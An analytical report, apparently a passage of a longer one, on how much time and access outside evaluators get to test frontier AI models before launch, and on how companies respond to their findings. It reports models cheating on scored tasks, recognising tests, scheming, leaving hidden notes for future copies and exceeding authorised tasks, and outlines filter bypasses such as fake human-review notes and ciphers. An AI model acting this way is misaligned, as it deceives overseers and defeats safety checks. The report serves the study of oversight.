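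Experienced testers get more done in the same amount of time. OpenAI notes that its red-teamers have worked with it over many launches and don't start from scratch with each model. The institute often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found some in every round. It takes far longer to establish that no flaws remain than to find one, and a company that fixes a jailbreak has to ask the testers to try again.

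The version may also change after the testing window closes. The institute reported a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI said it had addressed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute was then unable to test properly whether the final configuration worked. The length of its earlier testing therefore doesn't measure how well anyone outside OpenAI understood the safeguards that customers received.

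It isn't clear whether testing windows have become shorter overall. The windows in the table go from months to days, but much of that comes from the change in the kind of testing, so it is fairer to compare windows for the same evaluator. METR had seven days for GPT-4.5, two to three weeks for o3, three weeks for GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it judged to be an incremental improvement. The UK institute had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6, although it could presumably reuse much of its work on Opus 4.5, which came out ten weeks earlier. The US centre had a week for each Opus model. These are too few observations per evaluator to establish a trend.

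### The 20-day standards

Two documents from 2025 give benchmarks for testing time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days or more as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to AEF-1, evaluators "often" need at least 20 business days for the "various stages of evaluations" when a system is "substantially novel".

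None of the dated capability tests in the table lasted 20 weekdays. METR had five weekdays for GPT-4.5, between 10 and 15 for o3, about 15 for GPT-5 and about ten for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute had no more than five for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about six for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6, and SecureBio had six for GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 and o3 came out before the Code, so it didn't apply to them, but the later shortfalls are large. To complete 20 weekdays of testing before Claude Opus 4.6 launched on 5 February, an evaluator would have needed the model by 8 January, more than two weeks before Apollo received its first checkpoint.

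The red-teamers of GPT-5.6 came closest, with 17 weekdays before the preview, if it began on 26 June, and 26 before the general release. But they were attacking safeguards. Their testing time shows that OpenAI can arrange a longer window, but it is little evidence of how long METR or SecureBio had to measure the model's capabilities.

Both standards leave room for shorter tests. The Code says "most", which allows a different period for some risks and methods, and its wording applies regardless of how new the model is. AEF-1 says "often" and refers only to substantially novel systems, so it doesn't cover modest updates. Under AEF-1, OpenAI could defend the two weeks that METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by arguing that the model was an incremental improvement. The two weeks would be harder to defend under the Code, because OpenAI would have to argue that the particular risk or method needed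 less time.

A lighter test for a minor update requires someone to judge first that the update is minor. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement, but it did so through the evaluation itself, relying partly on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not independently verified. A short test justified by the company's own forecast is less likely to show that the forecast was wrong. A safer rule would let the evaluator stop early if its first results matched the forecast and use the rest of the 20 days if they didn't.

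The Code's basic requirement is also vague. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign it must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, where "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code doesn't say which applies to which model. AEF-1 describes its provisions as minimum operating conditions, but Charnock and colleagues find that it doesn't say concretely when an evaluator needs each kind of access.

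Neither sentence sets a deadline for the results to reach the people who decide on a release, or reserves time for the company to respond. A company could provide all 20 days, receive the findings on the last evening and launch the next morning without contradicting either sentence. AEF-1's reference to the "various stages of evaluations" may cover writing up the results, but not what the company does with them. For the red-teamers of GPT-5.6, the twentieth weekday fell on 30 June. That was nine days before the general release, which left OpenAI some time to act on anything the red-teamers had found by then, but four days after the first customers had apparently received access through the preview.

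## What evaluators say short testing windows prevent

Before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, METR had about ten days to test it and the smaller o1-mini, and could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' abilities. Both models reasoned and planned well. Small improvements to the agent scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. For example, a model may fail a programming task only because it formats a command wrongly, and an evaluator who fixes the format may find that the model can do the task. METR's scores were therefore only a lower limit on the models' abilities, but someone deciding on a release needs to know what the models could do in more skilled hands.

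The US and UK government institutes called the findings from their December 2024 test of the full version of o1 preliminary and partial (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They warned that an updated version might produce different findings and asked readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe to release.

In April 2025, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only "simple agent scaffolds", and that it expected better results from more elicitation. This was a warning about how far to trust the scores. TechCrunch's headline, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, made it sound like a complaint about OpenAI. But according to a later clarification in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR did not mean that it had less time for o3 than for o1.

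OpenAI gave METR more access to o3 than a customer would get, including earlier checkpoints, some internal test results and help interpreting them. METR found no sign of sandbagging (deliberately hiding abilities) in o3's outputs, but noted that outputs might not reveal it. Detecting it reliably would probably require studying the model's internal reasoning, and more days with the same outputs would not have changed that.

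### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

On 11 April 2025, shortly before o3 launched, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and the cuts affected both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups. Testers had six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the new pace "reckless" (reprinted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

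The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also summarises two technical complaints from the sources. The first was about fine-tuning tests, which train a copy of the model on specialised data, for instance in biology, to see how dangerous someone could make it. OpenAI had promised such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. These tests need custom data and outside experts, so they are hard to fit into a few days. The second complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints that it then continued to develop, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

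OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no standard requires fine-tuning tests, that it documents its methods openly, and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework.

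The report is good evidence that people inside and outside OpenAI felt rushed, but weaker evidence of how much time any evaluator lost. The sources were anonymous, so readers can't match them to particular tests. The report's "days" fits the week METR had with GPT-4.5 better than its work on o3, which lasted at least 15 days. The six months for GPT-4 also covered a different kind of testing.

OpenAI's reply is also only partly convincing. Automation speeds up tests that already exist, but METR complained that it had not worked out how to get the best performance from o3. Outsiders can check the claim about checkpoints only if they receive both versions. OpenAI's system card for o3 states that outside assessors received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but it describes METR as having evaluated earlier checkpoints.

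### What evaluators said in 2026

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, "in some cases just days instead of weeks". Those testers were anonymous too, but Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, spoke under his own name. He said companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He attributed short windows, restricted connections to the models and expensive benchmarks to that dependence. Having left METR, Chan can be frank more easily, but he may know less about its current arrangements.

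SecureBio has given the most exact account of a shortened test. It agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra and narrowed the scope of its work to fit. It then received four business days, or six calendar days, according to its disclosure, which NPR reported. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release and that he expects this to get worse.

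Evaluators can refuse such terms, or accept them and decline to draw a conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that this was a question of how much dignity they have. Refusing is risky for an organisation that needs the company's goodwill to get access to the next model, so the few public cases are worth examining closely.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a statement, which Apollo Research co-wrote and endorsed, on why Apollo gave no formal assessment of the model.

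Apollo received its two checkpoints on 24 and 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. The model launched on 5 February, eight working days after the second checkpoint arrived. Apollo therefore asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

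Apollo asked for new experiments rather than more runs of the old ones, and a calculation shows why. Suppose a misaligned model would misbehave in half of the situations it believes are real and never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises none of the tests, the chance of ten clean results is about one in a thousand. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the chance is 60%. If it recognises every test, every result will be clean, however many tests are run. Repetition therefore helps only if the model takes some of the tests for real situations. Otherwise an evaluator has to write new scenarios, check that the model finds them believable, run them and read the results. Apollo would have had to do all that before 5 February for the results to inform the launch.

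Apollo could have reported that it had found nothing egregious and added a caveat, but many readers would have forgotten the caveat. It declined to give this reassuring result, which Anthropic might have liked to publish. Anthropic printed Apollo's statement, described the engagement as inconclusive and launched the model based on its other evidence. Because Apollo had found no fault to correct, Anthropic could only have responded by waiting for better tests.

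The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of the same model, Opus 4.6, in three working days and did report findings. It used a prepared set of tasks to see whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and found no case of it. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier Claude models, but it was better at recognising evaluations. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which one was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models and 50% for guessing.

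The institute saw little spoken awareness where Apollo saw a lot, probably because their scenarios differed. Both had the same difficulty interpreting good behaviour. The institute had a narrower question and older models for comparison, so it could report numbers and note that the model might still sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it. The institute later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. Three days were enough to run tests it already had. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that such a short period allows little beyond limited automated tests.

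People disagree about how alarming evaluation awareness is. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said it was becoming harder to tell a model that is truly aligned from one that is responding to the test. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, answered that evaluators' scenarios probably share artificial wording that any capable model would notice. If Krier is right, evaluators could do much of the work of fixing their scenarios between launches, when they have no deadline. They would still need the new model to find out whether it recognizes the improved scenarios as tests.

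Anthropic also tested the model while suppressing its internal representations of being in a test. The model became modestly more willing to go along with misuse and harmful instructions, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look slightly better than it was. Evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers can't run this experiment, no matter how many weeks they have.

### What a hurried test leaves out

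Short testing windows usually limit elicitation first. One of Anthropic's tests asked Opus 4.6 to make a piece of code for AI chips run faster. The model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, but less than half that with the standard one. Anthropic's threshold was 300-fold, equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's work, so the model would have fallen below it with the standard scaffold alone. An outside evaluator with a week and a ready-made scaffold would probably have reported the lower figure, and its data would not have revealed the mistake.

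Fewer runs also make rare behaviour easier to miss. In METR's test, o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of attempts. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, an evaluator has a 21% chance of seeing it at least once in 24 runs, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. Behaviour can also cluster in particular tasks. On one task, which asked o3 to speed up a program, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. An evaluator who dropped that task to save time would have estimated a much lower rate of cheating.

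Someone also has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did at each step. Scores alone don't distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that failed because of a software problem, or a real solution from a trick. Evaluators use AI systems to sort the transcripts. Anthropic disclosed that under time pressure it had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model and to analyse the results. It didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. But it warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and that a misaligned model could exploit this to influence its own test.

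Building new tests takes the longest, and money can matter as much as time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Buying information about one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a modest set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. Canal would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

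Evaluators also don't always use all the time available to them. METR had no launch deadline when it tested DeepSeek and Qwen models that were already public, but it spent only about one workday on elicitation for each model. It acknowledged that other scaffolds might have drawn out much more capability. METR has limited staff and many models to test, so if a company offered it 20 days, its researchers might not spend all of them on that company's model.

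### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of more time

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 helps test whether time is the main obstacle, because METR had unusually good access and still couldn't produce a reliable number. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and a guide for outside testers on setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding software.

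METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. To estimate this, METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The estimate depended on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

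| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row extends past five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

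More time would have helped somewhat, because METR could have closed the loopholes, rewritten the instructions and run the long tasks again. It believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. More runs of the same tasks would have helped much less, because with ten times as many attempts and the same share of cheating, METR's figures would have been more precise but would still have disagreed. The 270-hour figure is also far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Measuring it reliably would require tasks that take a skilled person nearly seven working weeks, which nobody can write and check in the weeks before a launch.

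METR therefore relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on these, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. That judgement is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than a measurement, because the scores came from the company under evaluation and a trend poorly predicts a model that departs from it.

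METR also explained that a test before launch cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring. It was reassured that the model's bad behaviour, such as cheating and concealing what it had done, was easy to notice and that OpenAI had reported incidents from its internal use. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, and checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a related case for access earlier in development.

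Which version of a model evaluators test can matter as much as how long they test it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task that asked the model to evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The launch candidate refused outright. The railfree version succeeded on the large majority of attempts, though by a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. Even a month of testing the launch candidate might not have revealed this. SecureBio also tested the biology safeguards only after the limited release of 26 June, too late to affect the preview. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best performers refuse over 90%.

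### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI had the right to review what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said they had an informal understanding that OpenAI's communications and legal team would look for confidential material and leave judgements about risk alone. It reported that the review did not lead it to change any of its conclusions or its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight.

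METR said some company review was reasonable, since a company that shares technical details needs to know they will stay private. METR was also free to publish anything that relied only on information that had become public. The published record gives some support to its account of how the arrangement works in practice. METR's remark about the short test of o3 was published, and Anthropic included Apollo's refusal in its own system card, even though neither flattered the company involved. But readers can't see what companies have blocked or what evaluators decided not to write.

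Personal ties may also affect that decision. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with company employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, and disclosure at least lets readers take them into account.

An evaluator without time to run a good test of its own has to rely more on nonpublic information from the company, which lets the company block more of the evaluator's conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could not rely on its own measurement and drew partly on scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were not yet public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing the conclusion it drew from them.

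## Findings that changed a model, and how often companies report a response

Apollo Research gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, but the year before it had advised against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, even inside Anthropic, because the snapshot deceived people so often in its tests. Anthropic trained the model further and launched it on 22 May 2025. Apollo's warning may not have prompted the extra training, since Anthropic says it had already found much the same problem itself.

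The table lists this case with four others from 2025 and 2026. In the last one, the company's own staff made the finding.

| Product | Version tested | Finding | Time left | What the company changed | Outside check of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Early snapshot | Frequent scheming and deception | Unknown | Trained the model further | No second test by Apollo reported |
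| ChatGPT agent | Released product | Two flaws that let an attacker take over the agent's computer | None, since the product was already out | Fixed both flaws within one business day | None reported |
| Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Several prototypes | Universal jailbreaks and other ways past the filters | Unknown | Patched the filters and restructured its safeguards | The institutes tested successive versions |
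| GPT-5.5 | Pre-release safeguards | A universal jailbreak after six hours | Unknown | Updated the safeguards | Other red-teamers, but not the institute that found the jailbreak |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Deception and unauthorised actions, in OpenAI's own tests | 3 to 33 days when OpenAI announced its decision | Shelved the launch | Not applicable |

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo put the snapshot in situations where deceiving people would help it reach a goal, and in most tests told it to pursue that goal at all costs. It schemed more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before, and it sometimes stuck to its lies when questioned further. Apollo saw it try to write self-propagating viruses, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised against deploying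 the snapshot "either internally or externally". Outside tests usually come too late to affect internal deployment.

Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, along with its own explanation. It had seen similar behaviour in snapshots from about the same time, and it attributed the behaviour to the snapshot's excessive obedience to harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic traced this obedience partly to a training dataset it had accidentally left out. After several rounds of further training, it considered the problem largely solved, though the final model still acted somewhat more boldly than usual when told to pursue a goal at all costs.

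If this account is right, Anthropic would have fixed the model without Apollo. Outsiders can't check that, because nobody has published when Anthropic and Apollo each first saw the problem. Apollo's result may still have mattered as confirmation, since a second team had reached the same conclusion with its own scenarios. A company can also easily dismiss a worrying result as an artefact of the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside a test's specific settings. Apollo's scenarios were extreme enough to invite that objection, but Anthropic still took the finding seriously.

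The time left before launch is unknown too, but the response involved several rounds of training and retesting, which normally take weeks, so somebody must have noticed the problem weeks before 22 May. Apollo was also testing a model that Anthropic still intended to train further. A company can easily follow advice not to release an early snapshot if it had no plans to release it, but the same advice about the final checkpoint would have meant a delay.

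The system card reports no second test by Apollo, so Apollo's own results could not show whether the further training had worked. The evidence that the final model schemed less came from Anthropic. Rerunning the same scenarios on the release candidate would have been the obvious check, and it would have taken little work because Apollo had already written them. A clean result would have been weaker evidence if the model had learned to recognise the scenarios.

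### The safeguards of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser and a computer on a user's behalf, on 17 July 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product. It found two security flaws that, under some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in.

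OpenAI's engineers at first believed that other layers of security would prevent anyone from exploiting the flaws. The centre's testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

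That is the fastest response in any of these cases, but the product was already on sale, so there was no launch deadline to meet. The flaws also resembled ordinary software bugs, which have an identifiable cause and can be patched. If the centre had reported them the evening before launch, OpenAI could have fixed them by delaying the launch a day. Nobody can repair a tendency to deceive in a day, so the speed of this fix is little evidence of how a company would handle a late finding like Apollo's.

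According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025, in a continuing programme that covered both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. That was at least 47 days before ChatGPT agent came out and 68 days before GPT-5 did. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by adjusting its monitors. The one-business-day figure applies only to the two flaws reported by the US centre.

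In a continuing programme, a finding that comes late for one release can still help with the next. If the institute had reported a weakness on 15 July, OpenAI would have had two days to respond before launching ChatGPT agent and 23 days before launching GPT-5. If both products used the same kind of safeguard, OpenAI could have applied a quick partial fix to the first and a thorough fix to the second. When an evaluator tests only a single model, its work often ends at launch, and the next evaluation begins with a new contract and a new checkpoint.

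### The same institutes and Anthropic's filters

Anthropic protects its strongest models with Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that read prompts and answers and block material on subjects such as biological weapons. The US centre and the UK institute attacked several versions of these filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including some versions that Anthropic had not yet deployed.

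Some of the weaknesses were very simple. The testers could get harmful material past an early filter by adding a note that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed it. They also disguised requests with ciphers and swapped characters, or split a dangerous phrase into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer text. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had patched the first weakness and improved the filters against the others.

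One universal jailbreak, which encoded the whole harmful exchange so that the filters didn't detect it, led to a bigger change. Attackers could have got around a patch for that encoding by inventing another, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. No other company's response to an outside finding described here was as extensive. Anthropic could redesign its filters without withdrawing a product because the testers were working on prototypes.

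Repeated access also let the institutes check the fixes more thoroughly. They saw successive versions, so they could test whether an old attack still worked and look for new ones. As far as the public record shows, Apollo had no such opportunity with Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic wrote the account of the institutes' work and chose which weaknesses to include. It published no dates for individual findings or fixes, and it did not report that any had delayed a launch.

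### GPT-5.5

In April 2026 the UK institute rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. Transformer reported that the model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert about 20 hours. Anthropic had kept Mythos, a model of similar ability, from the general public, but OpenAI decided to sell a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and rely on its safeguards. The model would accept worrying requests only from people OpenAI had vetted through its Trusted Access programme.

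After six hours of expert work, the institute found a universal jailbreak, which lets anyone get around such an arrangement. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. The institute, however, could not properly test the final configuration.

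The red-teamers' results are some evidence of the model's safety, so Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, went slightly too far in concluding that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. But OpenAI hired the red-teamers and summarised their results itself, and blocking every verified jailbreak covers only those already found. The institute later found new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the institute's testers had spent six more hours on the final version's new safeguards and broken them again, OpenAI would have known that the fix had failed. Failing to break them in that time would have been weaker evidence that the fix worked. The date of the institute's original finding isn't public, so it's unclear whether OpenAI had time for such a test without delaying the launch.

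Hashim also complained that companies have no obligation to listen to the institute. In this case, OpenAI did respond, by updating its safeguards rather than adding a sentence to the system card. But it didn't wait until the institute could confirm that the update worked.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it announced that it had shelved the model because it had fallen short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model deceived more than its predecessor did. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

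The model had improved in at least one way. Jain said it had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. That persistence may have contributed to the trouble, since a model that won't give up has more reason to use tools it shouldn't, but this is speculation. OpenAI did not say which two safety evaluations had gone worse than for the previous version, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

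OpenAI announced its decision three to 33 days before the planned October launch. Its staff must have had the results somewhat earlier, but the case shows that a finding in the last weeks can stop a release.

There is no sign that external evaluators influenced OpenAI's reported decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra's release. Rai, NDTV Profit and the Free Press Journal all attribute the decision to OpenAI's internal testing and mention no outside group. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays the New York Times' account, which also gives the model's failure to meet safety standards as the reason. An evaluator may have tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement, but none has claimed or been given credit.

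Events outside the company probably influenced the decision. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another of its models had got into an Australian health database. In the week before the announcement, OpenAI had halted training of its top models on tasks involving external tools. Releasing a model with a known habit of exceeding its authority would have been hard to defend at that moment. OpenAI also had less to lose by shelving this model than by shelving a flagship, since it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

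Internal results had delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. The company expanded its safety testing and began the release 27 days after that announcement. It then presented GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so the regression in GPT-6.1 would have stood out after such a recent claim of progress.

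In both instances OpenAI's own staff raised the concerns. They can test a checkpoint without negotiating access, and the people who decide on the release know them and can ask for another experiment the same afternoon. An outside evaluator with the same evidence has to persuade a company that may doubt its methods and can't easily resolve those doubts under a deadline. OpenAI might well have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of an outside report, but this case can't establish that.

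OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its system card, in which OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Problems with honest reporting were among the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI evidently accepts some regression in this area, but without GPT-6.1's scores, readers can't tell how much it considers unacceptable. This time outside evaluators, including SecureBio, Irregular and the UK institute, tested the model before its release.

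### The Belfer Center's count

Five cases can't show how often companies respond to outside findings. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to count the responses in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard. They gathered 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings and then narrowed them down.

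| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, with a specific, proportionate and publicly attributed company response | 25 |
| Of these, without one | 154 |

The researchers used the developers' own safety frameworks to judge whether a finding pointed to a credible hazard. This is sensible because a company can't easily object to being judged by its own standards, but it leaves out harms that the frameworks don't cover.

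A finding counted as having a response only if the company took a specific measure proportionate to the risk, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and state explicitly that the outside finding had prompted it. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings (14.0%) met these criteria.

Casper and colleagues claim only that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently, in a way that others can attribute and verify. They group a company that fixed a model without announcing it, or only described the finding in its system card, with one that did nothing. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that companies ignore 86% of serious findings.

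The cases above show that whether a response counts depends heavily on attribution. OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT agent would presumably count, because the company described the fix and credited the US centre. Claude Opus 4 is doubtful, because Anthropic changed the model and published Apollo's advice but attributed the change to a problem it had found itself. In the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reports that it adjusted the limits on what the model refuses "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Readers can't tell from that sentence alone whether employees or outsiders observed the regressions, so even if outsiders did, a strict coder would have to record no attributed response.

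The replies to a government investigation published on the same day as the study would probably fail for another reason, since none of the companies named a measure it had taken because of the investigation. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026 and obtained information that could help plan a terrorist attack. It did so without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Google pointed to continuing improvements, and SpaceXAI and Anthropic described protections added since the tests, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra and said that the newer model generally refused more of them. The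 tests fall outside the study's set of reports, which ends in August.

The study also documented some policy uptake for 40 of all 211 trackable findings (19%), but only one involved binding action. The company percentage is based on only the 179 significant findings, and a finding may well appear in both counts. The policy figure matters to the timing of releases because companies are almost always free to decide what to do about a finding. If regulators had required them to act in even a tenth of the cases, a late result would have carried more weight in launch decisions.

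The counts in the study's abstract don't separate findings that reached a company before launch from those that came later, or record how many days a company had to respond. They therefore can't show whether early findings receive more responses than late ones.

### What the cases and the count say about late findings

Companies decide which cases the public hears about. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of the government tests in September 2025, and both wrote mostly about weaknesses they had already fixed. They have a good reason for this, since describing an unfixed weakness would help attackers. These accounts show that a company can fix a security flaw in a day or redesign its filters after an outside test, but not how often that happens.

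The count can also understate how often companies respond, because many repairs never become public. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, then 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, would have had some response. Nobody knows the true share. The count may omit reports that evaluators send privately to a company, because it starts from what evaluators publish. The UK institute's dozen or more reports to OpenAI were private, at least initially. If a company fixes such a problem before anyone writes about it, the count misses both the finding and the response.

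Missing reports could also make companies look better than they are. A finding that OpenAI neither fixed nor approved for publication wouldn't appear anywhere. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes exit clauses, which let a developer keep adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. The paper presents these clauses as a concession needed to get hesitant companies to take part. There is no way to tell whether companies fixed most of the problems in unpublished findings.

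The count also includes reports made without any company involvement. An academic who tests a public chatbot and posts the results may never have contacted the developer, and because the chatbot was already public, the developer could not have acted on the results before launch. Suppose that 100 of the 179 significant findings were like this and the other 79 reached a company before a launch. Companies could then have responded publicly to anywhere from none of those 79 findings to 25 of them (32%), depending on which findings the 25 responses addressed. The overall response rate would be 14% in every case.

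Late findings sometimes change more than the wording of a system card. OpenAI says it changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after an outside finding, and GPT-6.1 Astra never launched. But the effect of outside findings still seems limited. In these cases, they either led to safeguard patches, which are quick, or came while the company was still building what they concerned. In none of the cases has a company said that an outside finding made it postpone a launch, and the two delays to the Astra models both began with internal tests.

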